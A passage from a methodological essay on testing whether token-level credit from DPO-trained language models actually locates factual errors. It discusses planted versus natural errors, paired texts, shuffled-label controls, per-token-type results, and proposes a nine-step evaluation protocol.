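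The reported 56 per cent overlap between early and late tokens may not hold for other set-ups. It comes from a small model trained with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct used a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate 20 times smaller. If a tester uses the error labels to choose among many combinations of beta and checkpoint, the best one will look good partly by luck. The tester should instead choose by preference accuracy on separate pairs, and should repeat the training with several random seeds.

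### Natural and planted errors

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives practical reasons for planting errors: naturally occurring hallucinations are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models, and are expensive to annotate, whereas the exact location of a planted error is known. But a score that finds planted errors may miss the ones models make by themselves.

*HalOmi* (2023) compared methods for detecting hallucinations and omissions in machine translation, using both ordinary translations and translations from a model that the researchers had disturbed to provoke errors. It warns that conclusions from the disturbed model are unlikely to carry over to natural errors.

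*HalluPeer* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It trained detectors on scientific peer reviews with planted false statements. The best detector found all 20 false statements that annotators had identified in 1,161 real reviews, but its false positive rate was 22.1 per cent. If that rate applies to the reviews without false statements, the detector raised about 250 false alarms while finding those 20. With only 20 cases, a perfect result is also compatible with a true detection rate of about 86 per cent. And the detectors learned from labelled errors, which DPO does not provide.

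Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, describe a middle course they call semi-natural, such as asking a model questions while withholding the text it needs to answer them. The model makes the errors itself, but the method overrepresents errors caused by missing information.

The test can also use less obvious planted errors. In the Reddit example, an altered offer of "45k", the top of the range the applicant had asked for, would be wrong but plausible, and the reference model would probably assign it a much higher probability than "250k". Using the most probable wrong word for each error would weaken the improbability baseline and make the test harder for the token rewards too.

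A fair comparison could use several kinds of text, as *OptArgus* (2026) does. It tests detectors of mistakes in AI-written optimization models on clean examples, examples with one injected error, and examples with natural errors that operations research experts labelled. A clean set would show how often log-ratio credit raises false alarms, and comparing the other two would show whether it detects injected errors better than natural ones.

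### Pairs that differ in one word

Comparing a wrong word with the right one after the same text doesn't control for DPO's general effect on each word's probability. If few preferred summaries in the training data contained large salaries, DPO might have lowered the probability of "250k" everywhere. The word would then have low credit in the altered summary for a reason unrelated to the post.

Swapping the roles of the two words solves this. The tester writes a second post in which the offer really is 250,000 dollars, so that "250k" is correct there and "38k" is wrong. Here are invented credits for both posts:

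| Post | Credit of "38k" | Credit of "250k" | Right word minus wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of 38,000 dollars | +0.3 | −1.2 | +1.5 |
| Offer of 250,000 dollars | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Judging by the first post alone, the model seems to recognize the error easily, but in the second post the wrong word has the higher credit. The average of the two gaps, 0.55, measures how much the credit depends on the post's content, and half the difference between them, 0.95, measures a general bias against "250k". Most of the gap in the first post therefore comes from the bias.

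*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* uses a similar comparison to find the tokens that matter for a reward. It replays one response in two contexts that differ in one item and measures how much the model's predictions change at each token. In one example, a database query refers to a nonexistent table, "telefone", instead of "phone". Leaving out the database's error message changes the predictions mostly at "telefone". Leaving out the correct query changes them at the selected column and at the condition that joins two tables. The measure is a distance between predictions, so it shows where the missing information mattered but not whether the token was good or bad. For log-ratio credit, which has a sign, the tester could keep the summary fixed and change only the offer in the post. The credit of "250k" should rise, as it does in the table, from −1.2 to −0.5.

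If the right and wrong words have different numbers of tokens, the tester should add up each word's token credits before comparing the totals. Comparing only the first tokens could miss the difference, since two figures can start with the same digits.

### Shuffled labels and untrained models

A score might also pick out errors because of how any training changes a language model, whatever the preferences were. Research on image classifiers has a standard check for a similar problem with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly led to a classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed comparing a trained model's maps with those from a copy with random weights. A second check compares them with maps from a model trained on random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed. For an image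 of a handwritten zero, most methods produced very similar maps whether the model had learned from true or random labels.

The random-weights check is misleading for log-ratio credit. A language model with random weights spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. If it replaced the DPO-trained model in the formula, the credit would be a constant minus beta times the reference log probability, so the least likely words would get the highest credit. On the altered summary, the AUROC would fall to 0.27. The real credit would look excellent by comparison only because the check had reversed the ranking by improbability. Using the model from just before DPO training doesn't help either, because every credit would be zero.

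A better control is to shuffle the labels, choosing at random which answer in each pair counts as preferred, and run DPO with otherwise identical settings. If the resulting token rewards locate errors as well as those from the real labels, the preferences did not cause the success. Because random preferences contain little to learn, the model trained on them may stay close to the reference model. Ideally, its training should continue until its average divergence from the reference model matches that of the model trained on the real labels.

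*TLRS-DPO* ran a partial version by flipping the labels of 20 per cent of its training pairs, and reports a 2.9 per cent drop in performance. This shows that the training method tolerates noise, but the drop measures the quality of the trained model's answers, so the scores could still have moved to other tokens.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists rank correlation among the measures for comparing attribution maps, and rank correlation would suit token credits too. The comparison should keep the sign, because without it a word whose log-ratio credit moved from −0.5 to +0.5 would appear unchanged. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that the original checks dropped the sign, which may have skewed the results for methods where it carries meaning.

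*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes checks like this one as necessary but not sufficient. If correct solutions in the training data tended to have more line breaks, DPO could learn to reward line breaks. That reward would disappear if the labels were shuffled, so it would pass the check without locating any errors.

The outcome can also depend on the task, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed with images that contained several objects. The researchers knew which object determined the label, so they could check whether the map highlighted it. A similar test for DPO would use the same answers with two sets of artificial preferences, one penalizing only wrong numbers and the other only wrong names. If the token rewards can locate the cause of a preference, the lowest rewards should fall on the wrong numbers under the first set and on the wrong names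 under the second.

### Results by type of token

In the altered summary, the line break accounts for the entire gap between the credit and its baseline. Without the line break, both have an AUROC of 0.75. A tester who saw only a single overall figure would miss this and might wrongly conclude that the credit responds poorly to factual errors.

Reporting separate results for line breaks, punctuation, function words, numbers, names and other words shows which kinds of token get the wrong credit, without assuming that any kind is irrelevant. Deleting line breaks from every test would go too far, because they carry structure in poetry, and Zhao and colleagues found that their method could learn to give them more weight there.

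The breakdown also guards against the opposite mistake. Suppose that a set of 1,000 tokens contains 60 numbers and 20 errors, and 15 of the errors are numbers. A score that rates all numbers as equally suspicious, and all other tokens as equally harmless, has an AUROC of 0.85. Among the numbers alone, its AUROC is 0.5, because it rates right and wrong numbers the same. Comparing wrong numbers with right numbers, and wrong names with right names, would expose this.

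Probability ratios can vary by type of word for reasons unrelated to error. In *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's token probabilities changed during reinforcement learning, between when it wrote an answer and the next updates. The ratio of new to old probability differed from 1 by an average of 0.028 across about 3.4 million tokens, and by 0.053 for words such as "suppose", "since" and "wait", which often mark a turn in the reasoning. These ratios don't come from DPO, and the measure doesn't distinguish increases from decreases. But if DPO also changes the probabilities of such words more than others, they will often rank among the largest credits in a mathematical solution, whether or not a mistake is nearby.

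The first token of an answer should be treated as a separate type. Snel and Oh excluded it from one of their analyses because its probabilities differ from those of later tokens whether or not it is hallucinated.

### Credit that falls just before a span

Theory predicts that some low credit will come before the error itself, so a strict comparison could count a useful early warning as a miss. The tester can also accept the few tokens before each marked span, but this makes success by chance more likely. In a 120-token answer with one three-token span, a randomly chosen token counts as a hit 2.5 per cent of the time, or 6.7 per cent if the five tokens before the span are also accepted. The baseline must therefore get the same allowance, and the tester should report both the strict and the lenient results.

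Belikova and Rykov show how much a lenient measure can inflate a score. They tested one that gives a full score to any prediction lying entirely inside a marked span. Predicting a single character in each span scored 1.00, although the predictions covered only 3.1 per cent of the marked text on average. The same predictions scored 0.03 on a measure of overlap.

Smoothing the credit can create an apparent early warning. Yoon and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens had ratios on opposite sides of 1 in about 20 per cent of adjacent pairs. Multiplying each token's ratio by those of the next few tokens reduced this to about 10 per cent. If a tester smoothed log-ratio credit in the same way, a strongly negative value at "250k" would spread to "offered" and "was" before it, and the smoothed score would seem to anticipate the error.

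Sampling can help show whether a low reward on one token is related to a later error or only coincides with it. If "born" has a low reward in a biography and a false date follows, the tester can have the reference model continue the text many times from just after "born", and again with a different word in its place. If the dates are wrong much more often after "born", that would plausibly explain its low reward. Otherwise, the low reward probably has nothing to do with the date.

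### A protocol

A research group could run the following test with one open model of about 8 billion parameters, a public preference dataset and existing error annotations.

1. Before scoring any text, write down the formula for the credit, the direction that marks an error, the reference model, beta, the rule for choosing a checkpoint, and the way token credits combine into a score for a span or step.
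2. Train three DPO models from the same reference model with different random seeds. Train three more on shuffled labels, and match their average divergence from the reference model to that of the first three as closely as possible.
3. Collect at least 400 answers without errors, 400 with planted errors and 400 with natural errors that several people have marked. Use the same format as in the preference data, and set aside other answers for tuning thresholds. With 400 answers, a success rate of 40 per cent against a baseline of 30 per cent is a difference of about three standard errors. With 100 answers, it is only one and a half.
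4. For each planted error, choose a wrong word that the reference model finds plausible. Write a second source text in which that word is correct and the original word is wrong.
5. Score every token with the real credit, the credit from shuffled labels, the reference model's log probability and the trained model's log probability. Repeat the analysis of the credit after subtracting its expected value at each position.
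6. Report how often the lowest-scoring token falls in a marked span, along with AUROC and average precision. Break the results down by type of token, and separate the opening tokens of spans from later ones. Give strict results and results that accept a few earlier tokens, with the same allowance for every score.
7. Compare wrong tokens with sound tokens of the same type and similar reference probability, to see whether the credit adds anything to improbability. For the paired texts, report the part of the gap that depends on the source and the part that comes from a general bias against one of the words.
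8. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole answers, because tokens in the same answer are not independent. Show the results for each seed separately, and measure how often the seeds agree on the lowest-scoring tokens.
9. Count the test as a success only if the credit beats both the shuffled-label control and the reference model on natural errors, and still separates wrong tokens from sound ones in the matched comparison. Publish the credit of every token with the labels, so that other groups can try different rules on the same data.
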